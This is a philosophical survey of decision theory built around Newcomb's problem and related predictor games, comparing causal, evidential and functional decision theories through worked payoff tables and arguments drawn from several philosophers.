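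An evidentialist can also explain what is wrong with comparing Blue and Green without mentioning opportunities. Suppose the observer is right 90% of the time. A green-eyed agent who knows her eye colour can expect $100,000 if she takes one box and $101,000 if she takes both. For a blue-eyed agent who knows hers, the figures are $900,000 and $901,000. So among people with the same evidence, two-boxers do better. If the agents did not know their eye colour and taking one box were a reliable sign of having blue eyes, an evidentialist would take one box. But Bluecomb would then be Newcomb's problem, and the verdict would no longer be obvious.

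### How the predictor could know

Neal gives the opportunity reply a more concrete form by describing a predictor with no extraordinary powers. He sorts people into groups and knows how often the members of each group take one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor fills the box for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large one. He is then right about 77% of the time, both about one-boxers and about two-boxers. The average earnings are these:

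| Choice | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | About $770,000 |
| Take both boxes | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | About $231,000 |

Two-boxers are $1,000 richer in each group, but one-boxers are more than three times as rich overall. About 73% of one-boxers belong to the favoured small group, compared with about 11% of two-boxers. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox, and it can occur when the groups contain different mixtures of people.

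If the agent knows which group she is in and how the predictor treats it, she should look at her own column. Evidentialists agree, since her choice then gives her no evidence about what is in the boxes. Causalists and evidentialists disagree when the agent doesn't know her group, perhaps because the predictor sorts people by brain volume or by a gene. A causalist says she should still take both boxes, because she knows that two-boxing pays more in whichever column is hers. An evidentialist says only the last column fits her evidence, because her choice is a sign of which group she belongs to.

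Neal sides with the causalist. He argues that if the agent knew which causes linked her choice to the forecast, she would take both boxes whatever those causes were, so not knowing them shouldn't change her mind. Neal also quotes Ahmed's answer to this kind of reasoning, which is that her choice is evidence of what is in the box before she learns the causes, but not afterwards. Learning the causes therefore changes her problem, and assuming that this change is irrelevant begs the question against EDT.

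To support the causalist's side, Neal returns to the gene that causes both smoking and cancer. A healthy abstainer might ask a dying smoker, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer that she has the gene through no fault of her own. Evidentialists can usually accept this answer, since her desire to smoke was already evidence that she had the gene. Neal removes that evidence by supposing that everyone wants to smoke equally and that the gene affects which decision rule people follow. Smoking is then itself evidence of the gene, and an evidentialist apparently has to abstain. Neal finds the smoker's answer just as good as before. Someone who finds it worse has found where the two games start to feel different.

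Neal doubts that sorting people into groups could make a predictor almost perfect. A predictor that is right 99.99% of the time would probably have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, as Neal assumes, the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Taking one box loses her $1,000 if she is the real person, but causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box if she is the simulation. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real person to do well either way, the causal value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

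A causalist would then take one box too, and the averages would favour neither theory. This matters because one-boxing is most appealing when the predictor is almost always right. But the result depends on a disputed view of consciousness, and it doesn't affect the argument when the predictor is only 77% or 90% accurate.

### Fair comparisons and a deadlock

Both sides can accept that what two agents earn shows who chose better only if their circumstances were alike except for their choices and whatever those choices made a difference to. The comparison between Blue and Green violates this fairness condition because their eyes differ in colour, and neither agent's choice makes a difference to that.

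How the condition applies to Eva and Casey depends on what it means to make a difference. On a causal reading, neither agent makes a difference to the contents of the opaque box, so a fair comparison has to hold the contents fixed, and Casey then gets $1,000 more than Eva. On an evidential reading, a choice makes a difference to whatever it is evidence for, so the contents may differ between the two agents, and it is fair to compare $900,000 with $101,000.

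The argument therefore works only for people who reject the causal reading, and they have already rejected CDT. A quick argument for CDT has the same fault. It starts from the truism that we should choose according to the difference our actions make, then adds that making a difference means causing something. An evidentialist would reject the second step. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, and Terence Horgan, who favours one-boxing, called it a stalemate. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden have tried to break the stalemate with a game in which the causalist does no better even on the causal comparison.

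The deadlock concerns only what the averages can prove. A causalist may still have good reasons for the causal reading, such as Nozick's example of the friend behind the boxes, and an evidentialist may have good reasons for the other, but the averages add no support to either side's reasons.

Neal's "impersonal" version of the game is a harder case for the evidential reading. The predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. He fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Suppose an agent knows that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, thinks both equally likely, and regards herself as typical. Her taking one box is evidence that most people do the same. The expected return is 0.8 × 1,000,000 = $800,000 for one-boxing and 0.2 × 1,001,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = $201,000 for two-boxing, so an evidentialist takes one box.

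Yet no one-boxer ends up richer than a two-boxer from the same population. If one person finds $1 million, everyone does, and the two-boxers get $1,000 more. Neal concludes that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument fails here.

An evidentialist could reply by pooling populations, such as two towns of 100 people, one with 80 one-boxers and the other with 20. Across both towns, 80 of the 100 one-boxers get $1,000,000 and the rest get nothing, which gives the average of $800,000. The 100 two-boxers average $201,000. These averages are sensible for someone who can't tell which town she lives in, but the one-boxers' advantage comes entirely from mixing a lucky town with an unlucky one. One-boxers didn't do better than two-boxers in either town.

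Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, looks for a measure of success independent of both CDT and EDT. Sjölander ranks theories by the average payoff if a policy-maker could get everyone to follow the same one, for instance through education. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects a person to take both boxes. Imposing CDT gains each person the $1,000 in the transparent box but costs her Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001.

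The size of Δ depends on what the predictor looks at. If he picks up signs of which theory people follow, perhaps in their eye movements or brain activity, Δ could be close to 1, and followers of EDT do much better. If he looks only at age and sex, teaching people a different theory will not change his forecasts, so Δ is zero and causalists are $1,000 better off.

This is a clear test, but a causalist can accept its results without giving up two-boxing. The test measures how people fare when they are taught a theory before the predictor makes his forecast. A causalist can agree that a government should teach EDT to future players and still take both boxes herself after the predictor has made his forecast.

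### Could Casey have had the million?

The opportunity reply also makes a claim about what two-boxers could have done. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tests this claim against well-known examples from the debate about free will. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt challenged the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him if necessary. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Frankfurt held that Jones is responsible even though he had no alternative. Ahmed needs only the claim that Jones had no alternative, and builds up to Newcomb's problem in four stages.

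In the first case, Jones votes in the 2008 American presidential election by pressing a button marked O for Obama or M for McCain. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that monitors it for a certain neural pattern. The pattern always occurs shortly before Jones decides to press M, though it can occur without that decision. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama on his own. People who use such examples normally say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

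In the second case the chip only records what happens, and Black can't interfere. Jones then does have an opportunity to vote for McCain, since recording what he does doesn't remove any of his options.

In the third case Black can't control Jones but can control the voting machine. If the chip detects the pattern, Black reprograms the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones has an opportunity to press M, because nobody would stop him, but no opportunity to record a vote for McCain, because Black has ensured that pressing M will never have that result.

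In the fourth case the machine pays out money instead. Pressing O pays $1,000, and pressing M by itself pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern, Black reprograms the machine to pay an extra $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this. The pattern does not occur, he presses O, and he gets $1,000.

This last case is a Newcomb problem, with M as one-boxing and O as two-boxing. Whatever Black has done, pressing O pays $1,000 more. But everyone who presses M gets the million, because the pattern always appears before anyone presses M. An evidentialist presses M as long as she thinks fewer than 99.9% of people who press O show the pattern.

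Ahmed now applies the verdicts from the third case. Jones has an opportunity to press M, and Black has ensured that Jones has no opportunity to press M without getting $1,000,000. So Jones has an opportunity to get $1,000,000, and he can't excuse his poverty by saying that he never had the chance.

One might object that Jones could not have pressed M because the pattern had not occurred. Ahmed answers that Jones could have waited and pressed M later. He also suggests that a person's own earlier brain states may not remove his opportunities the way another person's interference does. The argument does not need the pattern to be strictly necessary. A prisoner behind a combination lock with 100 million settings might guess the right number, but nobody would say he has an opportunity to leave. Similarly, Black can deprive Jones of an outcome by making it sufficiently unlikely.

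Another worry is that Jones has a third option, waiting, and a causalist might wait in the hope that the pattern will turn up. Ahmed replies that the causalist would either wait forever or eventually give up and press O, and would end up poorer than the evidentialist either way.

The causalist's best answer is to define "opportunity" precisely. She can hold fixed everything that Jones's choice doesn't influence and ask what would have happened if he had pressed M. The pattern would still have been absent, Black would still have done nothing, and Jones would have left with nothing. In this sense, he had no opportunity to get the million.

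Ahmed grants this but points out that the same test changes the verdict on the first case. If Jones had chosen to vote for McCain, the chip would still have detected nothing beforehand, so Black would not have stepped in and the vote would have counted. A causalist who relies on this sense of opportunity for the boxes has to apply it to voting too, and therefore has to deny that Black deprives Jones of an alternative.

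Ahmed claims only that if Jones lacks an opportunity in the first case, the opportunity reply fails in the fourth. Many causalists don't rely on Frankfurt's examples, so they can say, without giving up much, that Jones could have voted for McCain in the first case.

Ahmed therefore also asks whether lacking an opportunity in the causalist's sense is always an excuse, using an example from William MacAskill. The opaque box contains either nothing or a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks we could reasonably blame someone who takes both boxes. Two-boxing does look callous here, but a causalist will say that the predictor settled the children's fate yesterday, and that two-boxing only seems callous because of the same correlation as before.

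### The professor and the electrical outlets

Repetition makes the case against two-boxing feel much stronger. *Newcomb University*, a short play by Elga (2019), shows a causalist, Professor Causey, walking down a corridor and putting his finger into one electrical outlet after another. Each outlet scans his brain as he approaches and predicts whether he will touch it. If it predicts that he will, it gives him a shock when he does and would give him a slightly worse one if he didn't. If it predicts that he won't, it gives no shock either way and would play a pleasant melody if he touched it. Touching is better in both cases, so he touches every outlet and gets a shock every time. Nobody has ever heard the melody, and the children and freshmen walk past the outlets unharmed.

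In the next scene, an evidentialist looks just as strange. Professor Evidentia is about to fire a stun gun at a visitor, for the visitor's own good. A week ago, a device predicted whether she would fire. If it predicted she would hold back, it gave the visitor 20 shocks that week. She expects the visitor's total to be one shock if she fires and 20 if she doesn't. So she prefers to fire, although she agrees the shock will have no good effects.

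Elga thinks the two situations differ only in inessential details. Most people's first reaction is that both professors are irrational, but few decision theories imply that both are. Elga suspects that the presentation misleads us in at least one of the cases. For example, we may treat an outlet as ordinary because it looks ordinary. Causey's daily shocks are weaker evidence against CDT than they seem, because an equally vivid story can make EDT look bad.

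Elga also lists replies that causalists can make. One is the opportunity reply, which says that every outcome typically open to Causey involves a shock, and he picks the milder one. Another is that anyone who expects to pass many such outlets would benefit from becoming the sort of person who leaves them alone. Perhaps Causey is irrational for not changing himself, or for continuing to work in that building. A causalist can agree with that criticism of how he runs his life.

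### When today's choice shapes tomorrow's prediction

The same reply is available in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that a causalist can change her habits before the predictor examines her, and that he will predict her choice with 90% reliability whichever habits she adopts. Becoming a one-boxer raises her expected earnings from $101,000 to $900,000, so by her own standards she should pay up to $799,000 for the change. Once he has filled the boxes, she should regard the change as a loss of $1,000.

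This follows from the causal formula, though it may look inconsistent. As Gallow explains, a causalist ignores correlations between her present options and states she can't influence, but she takes such correlations into account when she evaluates a choice she will make later. Before the examination, she can bring about both her future one-boxing and the forecast that goes with it.

Playing the game repeatedly in real life would give her many such occasions. Suppose the predictor expects her to do each month what she did the month before. Taking one box now costs her $1,000 and causes next month's box to contain $1,000,000. More generally, a causalist who cares about her total earnings should take one box today if doing so raises the probability of a full box next month by more than 0.001. The threshold is the same in Sjölander's comparison, because in both cases she gives up $1,000 to influence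 a forecast that the predictor has not yet made.

Over 12 months, starting with a full box, the causalist would take one box in each of the first 11 months and both boxes in the last, when there is no later forecast to influence. She would earn $12,001,000, compared with $1,012,000 for someone who took both boxes every month. An evidentialist would play the same way, including in the final month. She remembers what she did the month before, so she already knows what the predictor expects, and her choice gives her no further evidence about the box.

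Neal rules out such motives by requiring that only the money from a single round matters, which probably means that nobody can play twice. Wells's forgetful players don't have them either. Without these restrictions, Casey would have an ordinary causal reason to take one box in every month but the last.

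## Doors, envelopes and crates: choices that look worse once made

Two-boxing pays more in either state, so a causalist can recommend it whatever her probabilities are. In other games with predictors, no option is best in every state, so she has to rely on her probabilities. These change as she makes up her mind, because each option is evidence about what the predictor expected.

### Two doors

In another round of the game show that Gallow invents for Erica, the evidentialist, and Chloe, the causalist, each contestant opens either a black door or a white one. A predictor has put $100 behind the door he expected her to leave shut. Whichever door she opens, there is an 80% chance that he predicted it.

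| Option | He expected black | He expected white | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open black | $0 | $100 | $20 |
| Open white | $100 | $0 | $20 |

Someone who opens black finds the money only when the predictor is wrong, so she averages 0.8 × $0 + 0.2 × $100 = $20. Opening white has the same average, so Erica is indifferent between them and picks one.

Chloe has more trouble, because whichever door she leans towards, she thinks the money is probably behind the other. If she were sure of opening black, she would give white a causal value of $80 and black only $20. Neither door is ratifiable, to use Richard Jeffrey's term, which Wedgwood adopts in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. An option is ratifiable if, assuming the agent chooses it, no alternative has a higher expected utility. Two-boxing is ratifiable, since a causalist who is sure she will take both boxes still thinks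 that taking both is better.

According to the philosopher Schwarz, a popular way to repair CDT in the early 1980s was to require ratifiable choices, meaning choices that still look best once made. In his example, an agent thinks a white box is equally likely to hold $1,000,000 or $1. Its causal value is $500,000.50, far more than the black box beside it could contain. But if she chooses white, she learns that the predictor has almost certainly put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black one. The requirement sensibly rules out the white box, but in the door game it rules out every option. William Harper accepted in 1986 that such a game has no rational choice, but Chloe would rather find one.

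### Looking for a fair series

Chloe also wants to answer Erica's question about why she isn't rich, so she keeps looking for a single series in which to judge both players fairly.

When Chloe suggests using the proportions P(K), Erica asks which probabilities she means, since P(K) depends on how likely Chloe thinks she is to choose each option. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor, the probability of a full box is 90% if she is sure to take one box, 10% if she is sure to take both, and 50% if she thinks each choice is equally likely. Chloe decides to use the probabilities she will have once she has chosen.

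This gives her a definite test, on which a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the series of rounds an agent would expect to face by always making that choice. Two-boxers pass because they average $101,000, and one-boxing in the same rounds would have earned them $100,000. One-boxers fail because they average $900,000, and two-boxing would have earned them $901,000. But the door game defeats the test because it makes both doors irrational. White would have earned $80 on average in the rounds where Chloe opens black, and black would have earned the same in the rounds where she opens white.

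Chloe then recalls wavering between the doors until she was equally likely to open either, when they looked equally good. She proposes to evaluate strategies, which can assign a probability to each option. If she picks each door half the time, the money is behind each door half the time, and she calculates that every strategy would average $50 in that series, so none beats hers. Any uneven mixture fails because always opening the less favoured door would have done better.

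Erica points out that Chloe won't average $50. The producers banned coins and dice, so whatever settles her pick happens in her brain, which the predictor has scanned. When the money is behind the black door, she opens it only 20% of the time, and her real average is $20.

The $50 figure assumes that her picks are unconnected with the money's location, and Chloe needs that assumption. Suppose someone opens black with probability b and is as predictable as everyone else. The money is then behind black with probability 0.2b + 0.8(1 − b), which equals one half only if b is one half. So someone with another strategy could face Chloe's series only by becoming less predictable than she is.

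Her next proposal therefore treats everyone as unpredictable, herself included. Erica tests it on another game from the show.

### Two envelopes

The contestant can take only one of two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take Y, and nothing if he expected her to take X. He is right 90% of the time.

| Option | He expected X | He expected Y | Expected return |
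|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $0 | $100 | $10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $20 | $20 |

Let x be Chloe's confidence that she will take X. The probability that X holds $100 is then 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x), or 0.9 − 0.8x, so the causal value of taking X is 90 − 80x dollars. This equals the $20 in Y when x is 7/8. If a player takes X seven times in eight, X will hold the money 20% of the time. Every strategy would then average $20 if her picks had no connection with X's contents. The 7/8 mixture is therefore acceptable under Chloe's proposal.

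But Chloe's picks are connected with the contents. She averages $10 when she takes X and $20 when she takes Y, so the mixture earns (7/8) × 10 + (1/8) × 20 = $11.25. Erica takes Y every time and earns $20. Chloe claims that she did as well as anyone could have in her own series, but Erica points out that Y held $20 in all of Chloe's rounds too. Chloe then gives up the proposal. The amount she would earn if she were unpredictable doesn't show how she should choose when someone can predict her.

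### Wealth found and wealth added

Chloe now stops looking for a common series. She lets Erica compare each player's performance in that player's own rounds, but she changes what counts as a good performance. She asks how much a choice added to what the player would have had if she had chosen the alternative. If the options are A and B, the wealth added by choosing A is

Σ P(K | A) × [u(A, K) − u(B, K)]

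The probabilities are the evidentialist's because they are conditional on the agent choosing A. The difference in the brackets is causal because it is between two options in the same state. Under Chloe's final rule, a choice is irrational if the alternative adds more wealth or destroys less.

| Choice | Average earnings | What the alternative would have earned in the same rounds | Wealth added |
|---|---|---|---|
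| One-boxing | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Two-boxing | $101,000 | $100,000 | +$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

The rule endorses two-boxing and permits either door. Opening a door costs Chloe $60 on average, but she forgives herself a loss she could not have avoided. In the envelope game, the rule requires her to take X, which means forgoing $10. Erica forgoes $70 by taking Y but ends up with twice as much money as Chloe.

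Chloe accepts that the world can make rational people poor, because in her view creating wealth, rather than just having it, is a sign of rationality. She says we don't judge a rich heir's skill as an investor by the size of his fortune, because we want to know how large it would have been if he had invested differently.

Erica suggests measuring how much each player's fortune grows at the moment of choice, which would credit the one-boxer with $1,000,000. Chloe answers with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor pays the contents of the opaque box into the player's bank account the day before. The player can't check her balance and only decides whether to take the $1,000. Erica agrees that this is the same game in all relevant respects, and she would still leave the $1,000. But her fortune would not grow when she chose, while Chloe's would grow by $1,000. Erica's measure therefore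 depends on when the predictor pays, which is an irrelevant detail.

None of this persuades Erica. She thinks the million should count in favor of her choice because the choice is evidence that the million is there. Chloe replies that Erica had her rich series before she chose anything. The same disagreement produced the deadlock over Newcomb's problem.

The envelope game is still the harder one for a causalist to explain. A two-boxer can say that she took all the money in front of her. Someone who takes X can't, because she passes up a certain $20 for an envelope that, once she has decided, she expects to hold $10. She can reply that people who take Y pass up even more. An evidentialist can answer that predictable people hardly ever collect the $90 that Y-takers leave in X, since X is empty nine times out of ten for those who take it.

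### When the advice keeps changing

Chloe's rule is one of several that causalists have proposed for such games. The causal formula alone depends on the agent's current confidence about what she will choose. It ranks X above Y while she is less than 7/8 confident of taking X, and Y above X once she is more confident than that, so the ranking reverses as she begins to act on it.

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that cases like this refute CDT. In one of his examples, a person can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like them dead unless she is one herself, but she is almost certain that only a psychopath would press it. Wedgwood assigns pressing a value of −90 if she is a psychopath and +10 if she isn't, and not pressing a value of 0. If her confidence that she is a psychopath is below 10% before she decides, pressing has the higher expected value under CDT. But once she has decided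 to press, she expects to die. Deciding not to press would reassure her that pressing was safe, so neither option is ratifiable. Yet it seems plain to Egan and Wedgwood that she should not press.

Frank Arntzenius tries to preserve CDT by letting the agent choose a mixture. He starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. His agent raises her confidence in any option that looks better than her current state of indecision, updates her beliefs about the prediction, and repeats this until no option looks better. She then adopts the mixture that matches her final confidence. In the envelope game, she takes X with probability 7/8.

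In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that whether this works depends on what the predictor can foresee. In Plommer's game, a player opens box A or box B. One of them holds $100, and box A comes with an extra $10. The recommended mixture is to open box A with probability 11/20. Suppose first that the predictor foresees the mixture but not which box she opens. If he expects this mixture, he puts the $100 in box A with probability 9/20. Each box is then worth an expected $55, and so is the mixture, so she has no reason to change her mind.

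If he foresees the final pick and always puts the $100 in the other box, the player never finds it, so the mixture is worth only (11/20) × 10 = $5.50. Committing herself to either box would still have a causal value of $55, so the mixture is unratifiable. No other mixture is ratifiable either. If she opens box A with probability p, the mixture is worth 10p, while box A alone is worth 100(1 − p) + 10 and box B alone is worth 100p, so at least one box is always worth more than the mixture. Arntzenius gets $55 for the mixture by averaging the values of the two boxes, the same mistake Erica caught Chloe making with the doors. Averaging is legitimate only if the player's pick is independent of where the money is.

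Plommer tentatively prefers a proposal by James Joyce. An agent who follows it also deliberates until the options look equally good, but she does so because she should not act before taking account of the evidence her own inclinations give her. Then she may simply pick one. She doesn't need a regret-free mixture, though she can foresee that as soon as she picks up X she will wish she had picked up Y.

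### Comparing options within a state

Wedgwood, Gallow, David Barnett and Abelard Podgorski avoid the oscillation by comparing options roughly as Chloe finally does. Wedgwood takes the motivation from *The Lord of the Rings*, where Frodo wishes he lived in better times and Gandalf replies that people can only decide what to do with the time they are given. An agent can't influence which state she is in, so her choice should depend only on the differences between her options within each state, not on whether the state is good or bad. In the button case, she should not press, because pressing leaves her 90 units worse off than not pressing would have, while not pressing leaves her only 10 units worse off than pressing would have.

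The same rule gives a sensible answer in a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous. A traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in the city he predicts the traveller will choose. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, supposes that Death is right 60% of the time about people who go to Aleppo and 90% of the time about people who go to Damascus. A traveller who goes to Aleppo has a 40% chance of surviving, but would have had a 60% chance in Damascus. One who goes to Damascus has a 10% chance, but would have had a 90% chance in Aleppo. Aleppo involves the smaller loss, so he should go there. Evidentialists agree, because travellers who go to Aleppo have a 40% chance of surviving and those who go to Damascus have only 10%.

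In another of Wedgwood's games, though, the rule costs the agent money. An almost perfect predictor offers two boxes, Left and Right, and the agent takes one.

| Option | He expected Left | He expected Right |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $100 | $1,000 |
| Take Right | $120 | $500 |

People who take Left get $100 and could have had $20 more. People who take Right get $500 and could have had $500 more. Wedgwood recommends Left and finds this acceptable, but reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed. His followers would earn $400 a round less than evidentialists. They would also expect to regret their choice, as would people who take Right. A causalist who already accepts ending up poorer in Newcomb's problem may not mind. The game gives others reason to doubt that only differences within a state matter.

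Wedgwood also found it difficult to extend the rule beyond two options. A natural extension compares each option with the average of all available options in the same state. But an agent always has countless terrible options, such as giving all her money to a politician she despises. Suppose there are so many that the average is about −$100,000 whichever box the predictor expected. Left is then about $100,100 above the average and Right about $100,500 above it. Under the extended rule she should therefore take Right instead of Left, only because of options she would never consider.

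Gallow's version avoids a related problem, because its verdicts don't change when the agent gets new options that match existing ones in everything she cares about. They also don't depend on how likely she thinks she is to choose each option. However, in unusual cases with three or more options, it can favor an option that is worse than another in every state.

### When both options are ratifiable

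The versions of CDT also disagree about games in which each option looks better once the agent has chosen it. Suppose a predictor who is certain to be right has arranged two doors as follows.

| Option | He expected black | He expected white |
|---|---|---|
| Open black | $100 | $0 |
| Open white | $90 | $60 |

Weatherson sorts causalists into four groups by what they would say about such a game. Arntzenius and Gustafsson choose between the ratifiable options as an evidentialist would, so they open black and get $100. Wedgwood, Gallow, Barnett and Podgorski open white, because white pays $60 more than black would have, while black pays only $10 more than white would have. For Joyce, the answer depends on how confident the agent initially is that she will open black. If her confidence is above 6/7, black has the higher causal value and she becomes more confident that she will open it. Otherwise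 she moves towards white.

Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either door. Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects to theories like Wedgwood's by arguing that it is always permissible to choose an option one knows to be best. Someone who opens the black door knows she is getting $100 where white would have paid $90, yet she is irrational according to those theories. Spencer's principle does not help with the envelopes, where nobody can expect to be choosing the better one. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by stressing that what an agent should do can depend on what she believes she will do. On such a theory, the rational choice can be different for two people who face the same doors and differ only in what they expect to choose.

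### Three crates

Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015) examines theories with that feature. In their game, a predictor who is never wrong fills three crates according to which one he expects the agent to take. She takes one crate and keeps the contents. The amounts below illustrate the pattern their argument needs.

| Option | He expected A | He expected B | He expected C |
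|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take B | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take C | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |

Everyone who takes A gets $1,000,000, and everyone who takes C gets nothing. Yet a causalist who understands the game can reason her way to C:

1. B pays more than A if the predictor expected A, and the same otherwise. So she won't take A.
2. The predictor is never wrong, so he didn't expect A.
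3. In the two remaining states, C pays more than B if he expected B, and the same if he expected C. So she won't take B.
4. She is now sure that she will take C, that he expected this, and that all three crates are empty.

C is also the only ratifiable crate. Once she is sure she will take it, no other crate looks better, because none of them holds anything.

The reasoning works only if the predictor is perfect. Suppose he is right 99% of the time and divides his mistakes equally between the other two crates. Someone who is sure she will take B thinks there is a 0.5% chance that he expected A, so B is worth 0.005 × 1,001,000 = $5,005 to her. C is worth only 0.99 × 1,000 = $990. B is then ratifiable, so she has no reason to switch. But people who take B still average $5,005, compared with $990,000 for people who take A.

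Hare and Hedden think the game avoids the deadlock over Newcomb's problem, where each side does better on the comparison it favors. If we let the crates' contents vary with the choice, people who take A do far better than people who take C. If we hold fixed the three empty crates that people who take C face, every choice earns nothing, so C only ties. Because C does worse on the first comparison and no better on the second, they conclude that a rational agent would not take it and that CDT is false.

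A causalist can accept all these figures and reject the conclusion. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing also won on her own comparison, which holds the contents fixed, but that was only a bonus. Although she loses that bonus with the crates, the case against C still rests entirely on a comparison she rejects, which lets the contents vary. On her own comparison, people who take C do as well as they could have done, which is no sign of irrationality. People who take A could have had $1,000 more from B, given the contents they face, so her standard counts against A.

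I think this reply succeeds against the argument from averages, though it leaves the causalist defending a choice that is certain to earn nothing.

Comparing wealth added doesn't clearly help her. Under Chloe's two-option rule, crate B beats A, because people who take A forgo $1,000 and people who take B do no worse than they would have done with A. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because A adds $1,000,000 to what C would have paid, and C adds nothing to what A would have paid. The rule ranks the crates in a circle, like the job candidate's three contracts. Gallow uses a different rule for three or more options. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes another decision in which a causalist's choices seem to shift with the options on offer, leading to exploitable behaviour and long-run poverty. Gallow urges caution there too, arguing that causalists can avoid the shift once they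 understand when a choice among a few options is really part of a choice among more.

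## Open boxes and a baseball bet: when information costs the evidentialist money

In the games with predictors so far, the player chose without seeing what the predictor did. An evidentialist earns her million in Newcomb's problem only because she can't see this. If she looks before she chooses, she does no better than a causalist, and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a bet in which she seems to do worse.

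### Newcomb's problem with open boxes

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the rules are otherwise the same. The player sees whether the second box holds the million or nothing, and then chooses.

A causalist takes both boxes, as before. This time an evidentialist does too, because once she has seen the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them. If the second box is full, taking it alone gets her $1,000,000 and taking both gets her $1,001,000. If it is empty, she gets $0 or $1,000. The predictor expects her to reason this way, so he usually leaves the box empty. If he is right 90% of the time, both players average $101,000, while someone who takes only the second box, whatever she sees, averages $900,000.

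Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, uses this game to answer the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Players who leave the $1,000 will foreseeably end up richer. Arntzenius still calls them insane, and an evidentialist can hardly object, since EDT forbids leaving the money. If foreseeably lower earnings prove that a strategy is irrational, they count against EDT as well as CDT.

An evidentialist can reply, as she did about blue and green eyes, that we should compare only people with the same evidence. Among players who see the million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among players who see an empty box. This answer is consistent, but it limits her argument against causalists to comparisons of average earnings among people with the same evidence, and she needs a reason for that restriction.

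### A theory on which leaving the money is rational

Some philosophers deny that leaving the $1,000 is insane. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a theory that supports leaving the money, and Benjamin Levinstein later defended the theory with Soares. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her choice as the output of a fixed procedure that turns beliefs and goals into actions, and she asks which output would have the best results.

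Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. In the same way, a predictor who models the agent's reasoning accurately will arrive at the same choice as she does. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that FDT has almost the same structure as CDT. A causalist holds fixed whatever her act doesn't influence, while a follower of FDT holds fixed only what the output of her procedure doesn't influence. She thinks that this output does influence the forecast.

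The theory therefore treats predictors and genes differently. A gene that causes both smoking and cancer does not model the agent's reasoning, so a follower of FDT who enjoys smoking will smoke. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she gets the higher average payoff in both cases, whereas causalists do badly in Newcomb's problem and evidentialists in the smoking case.

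With open boxes, she considers what would have happened if her procedure led her to take both. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty, so she leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million in the second box. By the same reasoning, she leaves the $1,000 when the second box is empty, and gets nothing. With a 90% reliable predictor, this happens in one round out of ten, and she still averages $900,000 per round.

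Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that this amounts to winning. A player who sees the million would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and so would a player who sees an empty box. Followers of FDT do better only if we also give them credit for finding full boxes more often. Schwarz makes the same point about a man who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT advises him to refuse, because blackmailers seldom target people who would refuse. That may be a good reason to be known as someone who would refuse, but this man already faces the demand and would be far better off paying.

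A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that the comparison is impossible. If the predictor never makes mistakes, no causalist will see a full box, so we can't ask how much she would make from one. Schwarz replies that the predictors in these examples are very reliable but not infallible. If a predictor is right 90% of the time, a tenth of the people who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000.

Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to count the situations an agent's dispositions get her into. An engineer who wanted to build an agent with the highest lifetime earnings would count them, much like the policy-maker in Sjölander's test. But FDT does not always do well by the engineer's standard either. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have children, and knows they would make her miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised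 against having children, she would probably not exist, and she prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore advises her to have children. A causalist in her position remains childless and has a much better life.

### Games that pay people for following a theory

Any theory can look good if someone rewards its followers. Schwarz imagines a host who offers a five-star menu to guests with a record of endorsing CDT, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to guests who have endorsed EDT. The CDT endorsers eat better, but that is no evidence for CDT, because another host could reverse the menus.

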